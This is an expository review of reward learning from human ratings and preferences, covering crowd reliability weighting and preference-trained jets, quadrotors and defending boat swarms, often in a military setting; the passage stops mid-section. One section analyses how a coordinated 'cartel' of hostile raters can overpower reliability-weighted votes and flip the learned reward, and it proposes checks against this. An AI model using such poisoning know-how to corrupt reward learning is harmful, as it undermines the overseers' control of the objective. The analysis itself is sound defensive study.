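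Rose and colleagues also tried a different probability formula, based on the distance between the return and the middle of each class's interval. When all the intervals are equally wide, it gives the same probabilities as the original. When they aren't, it can give a higher probability to a class whose interval doesn't contain the return. With boundaries at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a return of 0.7 belongs to the lowest class, but it lies closer to the middle of the second interval (0.85) than to the middle of the first (0.4), so the new formula gives the second class a higher probability than the first. Even so, they found the new formula less sensitive to shifts in the rater's thresholds. They chose the best settings by checking the policies against the simulator's true reward, which an operator teaching a machine a new task doesn't have.

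*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), a third paper from the group, adds a second objective. Besides predicting the class, the reward model is trained to match a number computed from the rating, and the algorithm learns how to weight the two objectives during training. With 2,000 synthetic ratings per run, this method beat the original on six simulated bodies. With a well-chosen number of classes, it also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

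The original loss already penalizes distant mistakes more heavily, because its probability formula takes distance into account. In the worked example, the penalty is 1.25 if the operator says fair and 4.36 if the operator says bad. Wu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to justify the change by arguing that the original loss ignores the order of the classes and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. The new number also brings back some of the hand-written reward that ratings were supposed to replace. It is a logarithm, and for a 50-step clip in three classes it comes to 0 for bad, about 3.3 for fair and about 3.9 for good. This means a researcher has decided that getting from bad to fair is worth roughly five times as much as getting from fair to good.

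Two other groups have extended the method. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Korean institute KAIST replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can interpret images and text. They encountered a weakness that White and colleagues had also noted. An untrained machine does nearly everything badly, so nearly all the early ratings are "bad". A training batch may then contain no other class, which leaves the reward model without any contrast to learn from. The KAIST team made sure that every batch held clips from all classes and gave rare classes more weight. They also switched to a loss that is less affected by wrong labels, and this change helped most.

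The method beat other ways of getting rewards from such models in six out of seven groups of simulated household and table-top tasks. A real robot arm trained with it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when trained with a plain success signal. The only human judgment left in the reward is the written description of the task, so the method saves the operator's time but no longer learns from the operator.

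*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, University of Alberta, 2026) is the most thorough revision so far. Kharyal and colleagues object that the original loss pulls all the clips in a class towards the same value, although some good clips are better than others. Their method, R4, uses no boundaries between classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose the operator rated three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss, which is their mean, is 2/3. The algorithm uses a smoothed version of the ranks, because whole-number ranks don't show which way to adjust the network. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put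 every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one.

They also tested R4 with ratings from eight people, who each gave 100 ratings per task. On the hopper, policies trained with R4 scored 1,410 on average, compared with 724 for the original method. On a simulated arm that had to reach for a target, R4 scored −28 and the original method −45, where higher is better. Both methods learned from the same ratings, which makes the comparison cleaner than most in this field, although eight people is a small group.

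### What a rating adds to a preference

Ratings are called absolute, but the algorithm scores clips relative to one another. It always rescales the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1, so if the operator has rated every clip bad so far, the least bad one still scores 1. Once the operator rates a clip good, the algorithm can rank it above all the earlier bad ones without anyone having compared them. An operator who rates 100 clips, 50 of them bad, 30 fair and 20 good, has implicitly ordered 3,100 pairs, whereas 100 preferences order 100 pairs, plus any others that can be inferred by combining them.

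This advantage fades as the machine improves. Once nearly every flight is good, another rating of "good" adds little, but an operator comparing two good flights can still pick the better one. White and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with ratings and finishing with comparisons.

The 3,100 pairs also depend on "good" meaning the same thing on Friday as it did on Monday.

### Drifting standards and private scales

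Raters' standards drift as they tire and as their expectations rise. If an operator rates a wobbly hover good on the first morning and a much steadier one fair a week later, the algorithm will treat the wobbly hover as the better one. The boundaries can't correct this, because they depend only on how many clips the operator put in each class over the whole period. If the operator rates one flight in five good every day, the counts stay stable even as the standard rises. Preferences between two clips avoid this problem because the operator judges both at the same time, by the same standard.

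Random rating mistakes do less damage than drift. Kharyal and colleagues show that their method, given noisy ratings, in effect learns the average rating each clip would receive. It therefore ranks clips correctly as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, no matter how often individual ratings are wrong. Drift can break that condition because its errors all go in the same direction. How much drift matters probably depends on the task. Ji and Chen found inconsistent scores among GUIDE's 50 trainers less obvious in bowling than in the two maze games, which take longer and need more exploration.

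There are partial remedies for inconsistent ratings. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a screen that shows the new clip next to four the user has already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar movements. Users can revise the old scores as they rate new clips. With this method, a few users taught a simulated robot arm to press a button using about 300 scores. It makes rating more like comparing, and presumably slower. Fitting separate boundaries for each session would also stop ratings from different sessions from contradicting each other, but it would discard the implied comparisons between clips from different sessions, which are much of the reason to use ratings.

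People also use scales differently. Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose the number of classes, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put a single clip in a class of its own. Participants could also extend the scale downwards if they met a clip worse than any they had seen, which is sensible because they couldn't know at the start how bad the clips would be.

When a developer pools ratings from several people, such habits get mixed up with real differences in opinion. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured the effect for 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some squeezed their scores into a narrow band, some spread them out, and some scored everything high or low. Giving each person an individual correction, pulled towards the average when there was little data on that person, cut the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. The gain was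 real but small, and most of the error had some other cause. The correction also leaves each person's ordering of the answers unchanged (with a single marginal exception), so it can't repair drift. Whether the same figures would hold for clips of robots is unknown.

### Outside the frame

Even a perfectly consistent rater can only judge what the clip shows. For example, an operator might rate a five-second clip from a reconnaissance drone's camera as good because the drone descends smoothly to look at a barn and the picture is steady. The operator can't see that a farmer is standing fifteen metres from the drone, just outside the frame.

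What the machine learns from this depends on its other sensors. If none of them picked up the farmer, the rating contains no information about flying near people. If a thermal sensor did pick him up, the result is worse, because the reward model receives his position with the label "good", and the fitting raises the predicted reward for descending next to somebody. After enough clips like that, the model will have learned that people nearby don't matter, although no operator expressed that view. More ratings of the same kind would reinforce this error. Preferences have the same weakness, as does any feedback from someone who sees less than the machine records.

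A clip also leaves out what happens before and after it. White and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, which is enough to see whether a cheetah is running. For the hopper, Kharyal and colleagues found that 50 simulation steps were too few to judge and allowed up to 200. They avoided much longer clips because those make reward learning harder, probably because the algorithm gets one rating for the whole clip and must infer which moment earned it. If the drone's descent scatters a herd onto a road two minutes later, no clip of a workable length will include both events.

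Developers can narrow the gap by giving the rater a wider view, or a map of everything the drone's sensors detected. Kharyal and colleagues told their participants to skip any clip they weren't sure about. That helps when the picture is blurred, but the operator watching the barn has no reason to feel unsure.

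## Crowd-PrefRL: combining the judgments of many operators

Operators who give feedback to a military force will disagree, and some will be better judges than others. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that in three well-known language-model studies, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, although the training methods treated all the answers as one person's. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), from the Army Research Laboratory, describes a way to learn a reward model from a crowd's feedback without knowing beforehand who is reliable.

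### One label from many answers

The training loop is much the same as in Christiano and colleagues' preference experiments, except that every member of the crowd judges every pair of segments, answering +1 for the first or −1 for the second. The algorithm estimates each member's reliability from the whole table of answers and combines the votes on each pair $x$ into one label:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\, f_i(x)\right)$$

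Here $f_i(x)$ is person $i$'s answer and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The reward model then learns from the combined labels as it would from one person's preferences.

A plain majority vote sets all the weights to 1. Chhan and colleagues take their weights from the Spectral Meta-Learner, which Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. The method combines yes-or-no answers from advisers or computer programs when the correct answers are unknown.

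### Why agreement reveals skill

Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of comparisons. Two people who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%, hardly more than two people tossing coins. In general, if $p_i$ is the share of comparisons that person $i$ gets right and $a_{ij}$ is the share on which $i$ and $j$ agree, then

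$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

This is a simplified form of Parisi and colleagues' result. It holds when the two segments are equally likely to be the better one and nobody favours the one shown first. Shuffling the order helps to ensure this.

Calculating the left side requires only the raters' answers. Suppose three raters, A, B and C, are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A agrees with each of the others on 58% of comparisons, and B and C agree with each other on 52%, so the left side is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives $(2p_A - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 0.2 for B and for C, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. With more raters, the algorithm finds the set of weights whose products best reproduce all the pairwise figures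 at once (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix).

A's weight of 0.8 exceeds the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows A.

| Who is right | How often | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.4% | right | right |
| A and one other | 43.2% | right | right |
| A alone | 14.4% | wrong | right |
| B and C, but not A | 3.6% | right | wrong |
| B alone, C alone or nobody | 6.4% | wrong | wrong |

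The majority vote is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The gain comes entirely from identifying A as the rater to follow. A crowd can beat its best member only when the raters' skills are closer together. With raters at 75%, 70% and 70%, any two outvote the third, and the majority is right about 80% of the time.

The weights also undervalue a very good rater, as Parisi and colleagues acknowledge. If four more people who are right 60% of the time join A, B and C, the weighted vote's accuracy drops to 89%, slightly worse than A alone. The ideal weights would give A 5.4 times the influence of each of the others, but these weights give A only 4 times as much.

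The method also has to assume that most people do better than chance, because the agreement figures would be the same if A, B and C were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. It needs plenty of answers too. With 100 comparisons, each agreement figure on the left side of the formula has a typical sampling error of about 0.1, more than twice the 0.04 expected for B and C, so three raters would be too few for that session. Fifteen raters form 105 pairs, and much of the error averages out.

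### When raters share a mistake

The formula depends on the mistakes being unrelated. For any given right answer, B being wrong must not make C any more or less likely to be wrong.

Suppose B and C trained under the same instructor and always give the same answer, which is still right only 60% of the time. The same calculation now gives B and C a weight of 1 each, as if they were never wrong, and A a weight of 0.16, as if A were right 58% of the time. The weighted vote therefore follows B and C and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote would be no more accurate, but it wouldn't also rank A, the most accurate rater, below B and C.

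Operators can make the same mistakes for many reasons, including having the same training, being tired at the end of a shift and seeing the same camera view. If the camera view leaves out a farmer, all fifteen raters will agree that the descent towards the barn was good, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence of skill.

### Tests on simulated crowds

All the feedback in Chhan and colleagues' experiments came from simulated users. Each one judged segments by the simulator's true reward, with three random flaws: unreliability on close calls, extra weight on the end of the clip, and accidental wrong answers up to 20% of the time. These flaws produced error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in people. The users' mistakes weren't fully independent, because close calls are hard for everyone, so the method coped with at least that mild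 form of shared error.

The first experiment used 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users to judge a simulated two-legged walker. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and in nearly all of them it also beat the best individual. Its advantage over the majority vote was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points. As expected, the advantage was larger when users' error rates varied more, because the majority vote gives everyone equal weight, which is right when users are equally reliable. Crowd size had little effect on the advantage.

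To test whether a few points of label accuracy matter, the researchers trained policies with two crowds of 15 on three tasks: the walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah. They chose the first crowd because its weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate than its majority vote, and the second because the two votes were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, the weighted labels produced better policies on all three tasks, and on both walking tasks the policies came close to those trained on perfect labels. With the second, there was little to gain from weighting. Chhan and colleagues think small improvements in the labels compound, because a better reward model early on leads to better behaviour to compare later. Each curve averages six of ten runs, leaving out the two best and the two worst. According to the abstract, these policies also beat those trained on any single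 user's preferences, but the researchers compared the crowd with individuals only on the labels.

The method takes a lot of people's time. Every user had to answer every comparison, up to 1,000 for the two-legged walker and up to 2,000 for the four-legged one. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons would take each of 15 operators 50 to 83 minutes. If each operator had compared different pairs, together they would have labelled 15,000 pairs in the same time.

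Real crowds have been harder to learn from. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several reward-learning methods on crowd-sourced preferences, and none predicted the answers well. The methods assumed a single annotator, and the paper suggests that the crowd may have held several different preferences.

Ji and Chen compared three ways of pooling the judgments of GUIDE's 50 human trainers. Training a reward model for each person and averaging the models' votes did better than fitting one model to everybody's data in the two maze games, but worse in bowling. Averaging beat a yes-or-no majority vote in all three games. An average preserves how divided the crowd was, whereas Crowd-PrefRL gives a pair that split the crowd 8 to 7 the same label as a unanimous one. Ji and Chen gave every trainer's model an equal vote, so their result supports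 pooling but doesn't test weighting trainers by reliability.

### Careless or cautious?

So far, every pair has had a right answer. Suppose instead that 15 careful operators judge reconnaissance flights by different standards. Eleven prefer the flight that searches faster, and four prefer the one that stays further from houses. If the two standards conflict on 40% of pairs, the four cautious operators agree with the rest on the other 60%, and each gets about 30% of a majority member's weight. Careless raters who were wrong on 40% of pairs would get 20%.

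If the standards conflict on 70% of pairs, the weights of the four cautious operators become negative. The algorithm then counts their votes in reverse, so when one of them prefers the flight that kept clear of the houses, that vote raises the score of the flight that didn't.

The two cases can be told apart by how often the raters agree with each other. Two careless raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs, while two cautious operators agree on all of them. Chhan and colleagues used such patterns to look for minorities. In their simulation of a one-legged hopper, 11 users preferred running forward and 4 preferred jumping high. From 100 comparisons, the weights fell into two groups, divided near zero. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a standard clustering program found both groups without being told how many to expect. The researchers then combined the votes within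 each group. Measured against each group's own objective, the resulting labels had about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority.

Those results came from a hopper early in its training. Later, when it had learned to run and jump at the same time, the runs that were better on one objective were usually better on the other, so the minority no longer showed up in the statistics, although the users' objectives hadn't changed. Similarly, a laboratory that showed its operators only flights over empty desert would find no disagreement about civilians, even if they did disagree.

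Even a clearly separate group could be people with different values, people who all misread the instructions, or people working together to mislead the machine. The answers alone can't settle which, so somebody has to ask them. A single cautious operator is harder still to detect, having nobody to agree with. Repeating some comparisons would help, because a careless rater will often contradict an earlier answer and a cautious one seldom will. (A person's standards can also drift, so the repeats should come soon after the originals.)

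Many reliability methods cannot make this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ, and describes a common approach that gives each annotator a single reliability number. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has a true preference, although it says disagreement is greatest on "controversial or subjective topics". *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 real people who had judged language-model answers. It rated most of them highly reliable and discounted the judgments of a sizeable minority. Models trained this way scored better on a standard benchmark, but that does not show whether the people in the minority were careless or wanted something else from the answers.

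Chhan and colleagues leave open what to do with a minority once it is found. They suggest balancing the groups' objectives, learning a separate reward model for each group, or letting people set the weights. Separate models lead towards fitting a machine to one chosen person, which is the approach of DARPA's In the Moment programme. Averaging the operators' labels would at least preserve some of the dissent. An 11-to-4 split gives a label of 0.73, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, while a label of 1 pushes the gap as wide as the fitting allows. But how far a drone should stay from houses is a decision for a commander, and a force that lets the algorithm settle it by headcount may not notice that a decision has been made.

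### Raters who mean harm

Parisi and colleagues also considered a "cartel", a group that secretly answers according to its own target. A cartel is mathematically the same as a minority with different values, and Chhan and colleagues applied the analysis to such minorities. When cartel members made up 20% of a simulated crowd, the weighted vote was still nearly perfect, but the majority vote was far from perfect. Every method failed once the cartel grew too large.

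The size of cartel the algorithm can withstand depends on the honest raters' skill. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the weighted vote ignores the cartel as long as the honest raters' squared weights add up to more than the cartel's. Twelve honest people who are right 70% of the time contribute 12 × 0.4² = 1.92, while three people who coordinate perfectly contribute 3. By this condition the algorithm would follow the three and be right half the time, while a majority vote of all fifteen would still be right about 86% of the time. Reliability weighting therefore protects best against a loosely organised group. A force that uses it should check the result against a plain vote and against some comparisons whose answers it already knows.

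*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that learns the reward model and each person's trustworthiness together. It multiplies the predicted gap between two segments by a trust value for the person judging them. This value moves towards 1 for people who agree with the reward model, towards 0 for those who answer at random, and towards −1 for those who consistently disagree with it, whose answers the algorithm then reverses. People don't have to judge the same pairs, which removes Crowd-PrefRL's main practical drawback.

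The method taught a robot arm to sweep an object into a hole with about 85% success, using preferences from four simulated raters, one of whom always gave the wrong answer. Training on the true reward reached 100%, and the best rival method for handling bad labels did about half as well as the new one. A rater who always lies can be more useful than one who guesses at random, because reversing the lies gives the correct preferences. A rater who lies only some of the time is harder to use, and the algorithm mostly discounts that person's answers.

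The method requires honest raters to outnumber hostile ones. In separate tests with ten simulated raters, it recovered the right reward about 99% of the time when honest raters were the majority, but otherwise it learned the opposite reward and marked the honest raters as liars. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that when people hold different values, reversing a dissenter's answers could override valid preferences.

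### From crowds to command staffs

Crowd-PrefRL's users all judge the same clips and have equal standing. A headquarters staff is a harder case, because an intelligence officer, a logistics officer and a commander know different things and are responsible for different decisions. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the Army Research Laboratory would need to extend learning from feedback to such staffs. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

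Its main example is the course of action, the Army's term for a candidate plan. Staffs now plan in a slow series of steps. Madison and colleagues want software that drafts and analyses several courses of action at once while staff officers correct, rate or compare them. The system could weight each officer's feedback by expertise or by the quality of earlier input. It would keep what it had learned when people moved to other posts, take feedback at several levels of command, and continue working if suddenly only two people were available. Some officers would take on new jobs, such as checking incoming data for enemy deception.

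The paper lists many of Crowd-PrefRL's difficulties as open problems for a staff too, including working with people who are available only some of the time, deciding when and how to learn from conflicting feedback, and "effectively propagating critical information from minority crowd members". The last matters most in planning. If only one officer in fifteen knows that a bridge is down, that officer will disagree with the others about every plan that crosses it, and a method that measures reliability by agreement will discount that officer's correct judgments. Madison and colleagues expected small applications to appear more widely within five years and more advanced systems by 2040.

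Later experiments have tested parts of this agenda. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a 2025 workshop paper by Czempin and others, including Novoseller and Lawhern, described a method that learns a reward model together with each annotator's expertise, which can vary with the situation. This would suit a military staff, where a logistics officer may be reliable on fuel but not on terrain. But the method worked from stored data, assumed that no annotator was hostile, and used a trusted set of answers to choose the final model. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to save people's time by choosing which of the machine's actions to ask a mixed crowd about. It reports faster learning, especially where the same action always has the same result. Ji and Chen's pooling experiment did use real people's judgments, but only of simple games, where a good move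 is much easier to recognise than a good military plan.

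## Preference learning on jets, quadrotors and naval drones

Most of the experiments so far used jointed figures in a physics simulator or programs playing old video games, but preferences have also been used in real aviation. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, note that the developers of ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system, used experts' preferences to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

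Three later experiments used preferences to teach vehicles. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) worked with simulated fast jets. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small quadrotor to fly loops. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjusted the tactics of a group of unmanned boats.

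| Experiment | Institution | Funding | Purpose | Who judged | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley and colleagues | University of Bristol | Thales, a defence and aerospace company, and a UK research council | Handling of military jets, without weapons | Programs | No |
| Merk and colleagues | University of Zurich | European Union | Civilian | Programs, and one person | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | KAIST and the Korea Military Academy | None named | Defending an island against attacking boats | A program that ChatGPT wrote | No |

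ChatGPT wrote the program for the naval study, but no language model looked at what the boats did.

### A reward model that people can read

Fast jet pilots can recognise good handling but can't always explain what makes it good. Bewley and colleagues wanted to capture that knowledge in a form an instructor or a safety inspector could check. The researchers set three tasks, each lasting 20 to 25 seconds: turning onto another jet's straight path and following it, chasing a jet that flies erratically, and approaching a runway.

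Real pilots would have been costly, so programs did the judging. Each program compared flights using a hand-written formula that the learning algorithm never saw. For the chase, the formula was

$$R_{\text{chase}} = -\left(|d - 20| + 10\,\ell + 5\,\rho + 100\,[h < 50]\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $\ell$ is the angle between the jet's nose and the other jet, and $\rho$ is the roll angle. The last term subtracts 100 points for every second below an altitude of 50, in the simulator's units. A level jet pointing straight at its target from a distance of 30 scores −10 per second, or −110 if it is also below that altitude. The researchers spent several hours adjusting the three formulas until they encouraged sensible flying. Preference learning is meant to replace this kind of manual work.

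The reward model is a tree of yes-or-no questions, each about one of 30 features, such as distance, closing speed, altitude, roll, g-force or thrust. Bewley and colleagues chose the features with engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control. The answers for each second of flight lead to exactly one endpoint, called a leaf, which has a fixed reward.

To build the tree, the algorithm first estimates an overall score for each flight by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the judge's preferences. It spreads that score evenly over the flight's seconds, and the reward for a leaf is the average over all the seconds that land in it. Suppose three 20-second flights have scores of −10, −20 and −40, or −0.5, −1 and −2 per second. If they spend 4, 2 and 3 seconds in a certain leaf, its reward is

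$$\frac{4(-0.5) + 2(-1) + 3(-2)}{9} \approx -1.1$$

This is crude, because a well-flown second in a bad flight gets the bad flight's score. Like Deep TAMER's delay window, the method relies on repetition to identify which moments mattered.

The algorithm grows the tree by adding whichever question most reduces the number of preferences the tree gets wrong. Then it removes questions that contribute too little to justify the extra size. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

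The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. Bewley and colleagues use it to explain one poor flight in terms an instructor could repeat to a trainee almost word for word. For the first 16 seconds the reward rises as the jet closes to a distance between 43.3 and 73. Then the jet drops below an altitude of 50, which puts it in a different leaf, and the reward falls sharply.

The tree also lets a reader trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. Only 30 seconds of flying, from four flights, fell into the low-altitude region. The evidence for the altitude rule includes 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this region and one that entered only the neighbouring region above it. The judge chose the flight that stayed higher every time.

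The tree also makes visible two errors that could go unnoticed in a neural network. The judge's ideal distance was 20, but the tree's smallest distance threshold is 43.3, so it scores a jet at 40 no differently on distance from a jet at 20. One leaf is based on a single second of one flight. Because that flight was the eighth best of the 200, the leaf gives a high reward to a jet that is much too far from its target.

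The tree is readable, but it can use only the 30 features the engineers chose, all of which describe the jet itself or its position relative to the other jet or the runway. If a pilot marked a chase down for passing over a town, the tree would have to account for that judgment using altitude, speed or another of those features.

The experiment also separates the jet's objective from its model of how it moves, more cleanly than most experiments do. To choose its controls, the jet predicts where different control sequences would take it over the next ten seconds and scores those predictions with the tree. The prediction model was trained on random flying before the judging began and stayed fixed afterwards, so the preferences changed only the objective.

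### What readability costs

Bewley and colleagues measured the loss in performance on a scale where 0% means flying as well as a jet that uses the judge's own formula, and 100% means flying no better than at random. With neural networks as reward models, the median loss was within 3 points of zero on all three tasks. With trees, it was 12% for following, 4% for chasing and 5% for landing. Each median is from ten runs, each with 1,000 preferences.

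The largest loss came on following, the easiest task. The formula for following is a weighted sum of three features, and a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with steps. The researchers suspect that the gap narrows as the true objective becomes more complicated, but three tasks are too few to establish that. In the chase, the jet trained with the best tree broke the altitude limit in 8 of 500 flights, even though the tree had the right limit.

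In the following and landing tasks, trees also predicted the judge's choices more accurately than networks did, but the jets trained with trees flew worse. A reward model can therefore predict the recorded preferences more accurately and still be a worse objective.

The trees still worked when up to about 20% of comparisons were answered wrongly, and a quarter of the data was nearly enough. The study that Chhan and colleagues used for their simulated crowds found human error rates of 12% to 37%, so real pilots might or might not be accurate enough. Bewley and colleagues left testing this to future work. They also propose learning a separate tree for each expert. That could help with the problem of the careless and the cautious operator, since a cautious operator's tree should contain a readable question about distance to houses, if that is among the features.

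### Five networks and their disagreements

Merk and colleagues kept neural networks but trained five together. Their main task was the powerloop, in which a quadrotor flies vertical circles, turning upside down at the top. A hand-written reward for this task adds points for speed along a target circle and subtracts them for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

In the ensemble, each of the five networks predicts the reward at every moment of a clip lasting 1.25 seconds. The average of their predictions serves as the estimated reward, and their spread (the standard deviation) shows how uncertain the estimate is. Call the totals for a clip $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

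$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With estimated totals of 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula always gives 73%. This formula gives 92% if the spread for each clip is 0.5, and 64% if it is 2. If the person then chooses the second clip, the penalty is 2.5 in the confident case and 1.0 in the uncertain one, so a surprising answer matters most where the networks had agreed.

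If all five networks agreed exactly, the formula would predict the preference between any two unequal clips with complete certainty. An added penalty prevents this by keeping the average spread near 0.05 per step. The formula may still be overconfident, because it treats each network's errors at successive steps as unrelated. Under that assumption, a spread of 0.05 per step gives a total of 0.39 over 60 steps. But a network that scores one step too high probably scores the next too high as well, and if all its errors went in the same direction, the total would be 3.

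The algorithm uses the disagreement in two other ways. It asks the annotator to compare pairs on which the networks disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. During training, it also adds a random bonus, averaging about 0.8 times the spread, to the reward for behaviour on which the networks disagree. Without some incentive of this kind, quadrotors often never got beyond a half-flip. Before each round of retraining, the algorithm tests every network on the newest preferences and restarts the worst one from scratch.

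### What the 60.7% and the 88.4% measure

The researchers first tested the ensemble with a programmed judge that applied the hand-written reward. Training directly on that reward gave an average best score of 432. The standard preference method reached 239, or 55.2% of that score, and the ensemble reached 382, or 88.4%. These percentages are rough because each method had only three runs and the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 191, 158 and 81, respectively.

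Merk and colleagues' quadrotor results don't support their claim that most of the gain came from the new probability formula and the exploration bonus. The formula raised the score from 239 to 281, but adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and the score rose to 382 only with restarting the worst network. Perhaps a badly wrong network creates so much disagreement that the bonus steers the quadrotor toward that network's errors.

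A human annotator then replaced the programmed judge, viewing 1,064 pairs of clips and giving 1,000 usable answers in 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training. Of those answers, 76 were ties. On the other 924 pairs, the annotator agreed with the hand-written reward 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotator had also designed that reward, so the disagreement can't come from misunderstanding the task. The researchers conclude that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, and that a formula scoring one moment at a time misses much of this.

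That is probably part of the explanation. But they don't report whether the annotator gave the same answer when shown a pair twice, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, especially since the algorithm picked many of the pairs because they were hard to judge. The annotator also saw the flight from a fixed viewpoint and couldn't see the motor commands, which the formula penalises for jerkiness, so on such points the formula may draw on more information than the annotator had.

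The 88.4% also measures success by a formula that its own designer contradicted in four pairs out of ten. It usefully shows that the ensemble can recover a hidden objective from comparisons, but not that a person would like the result 88.4% as much.

The flights are more convincing. The researchers put policies from the simulator on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training, and it flew continuous powerloops. All four versions worked, including the best policy from the standard method, so the flights don't show that the ensemble is better. The researchers then taught it a vertical figure of eight using only human preferences, with no hand-written reward for that manoeuvre, and the quadrotor flew that too. A person's comparisons had set the objective of a real aircraft, although the person was an expert and the aircraft was very small.

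### Praise and blame in a swarm

Kim and colleagues started with an effective policy trained on a hand-written reward. In their simulation, five boats defend an island against five attackers that are faster (35 knots against 25) but simply head straight for it. A defender wears down any attacker within 150 metres, and the defence fails if a single attacker gets through. After 100 million training steps, the defenders succeeded in 85% of battles.

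Users might still object to how the defenders acted. Such objections reflect what the researchers call implicit preferences, which are standards users hold but haven't written into the reward. They tested three: staying inside a set circle, not crossing another defender's path dangerously, and dividing up the attackers so that each defender takes one.

If an operator says only that one battle went better than another, the feedback doesn't identify which of the five boats deserved the credit. Deep TAMER has the same problem with time, because its feedback doesn't identify which moment the trainer was judging. Kim and colleagues therefore have the judge mark each boat in a battle as good or poor. Every good boat then counts as preferred to every poor one, so a battle with three good boats and two poor ones provides six preferences. The reward model takes one boat's track and the tracks of the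 others as input, and gives that boat a score at the end of the battle. The researchers fit the model with the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing pairs of boats instead of pairs of clips.

The table shows how often the reward model predicted the preferences correctly. For the last three columns, the researchers deliberately made some of the boat-by-boat labels wrong.

| Standard | Whole-team feedback | Boat-by-boat feedback | 1% wrong labels | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
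|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| One attacker each | 84.0% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.0% |

Judging single boats helped most when the standard was about how the boats behaved towards each other. Wrong labels did little harm, but this was a mild test. The highest error rate tested, 10%, is below the rates Chhan and colleagues took from human studies, and the errors were random rather than mistakes that several operators share. The researchers also didn't train any policies on the noisy labels, so the table shows only that the errors had little effect on the reward model.

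When all five boats do badly, the method has no good boat to compare them with, so it forms no pairs and the reward model gets no training data from that battle. An operator who thinks the whole swarm did badly cannot express that.

It also needs many labels. Each reward model used 10,000 battles, and an operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need 83 hours. The researchers instead had a program label the battles by applying fixed criteria to the logs. So the preferences in this study did not come from human labels, and they were not really implicit, since somebody had to write them down as criteria.

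### When the preference outweighs the mission

The researchers then trained the policy for another 10 million steps on the sum of the original reward and the learned one:

$$\text{total} = \text{mission reward} + \lambda \times \text{learned reward}$$

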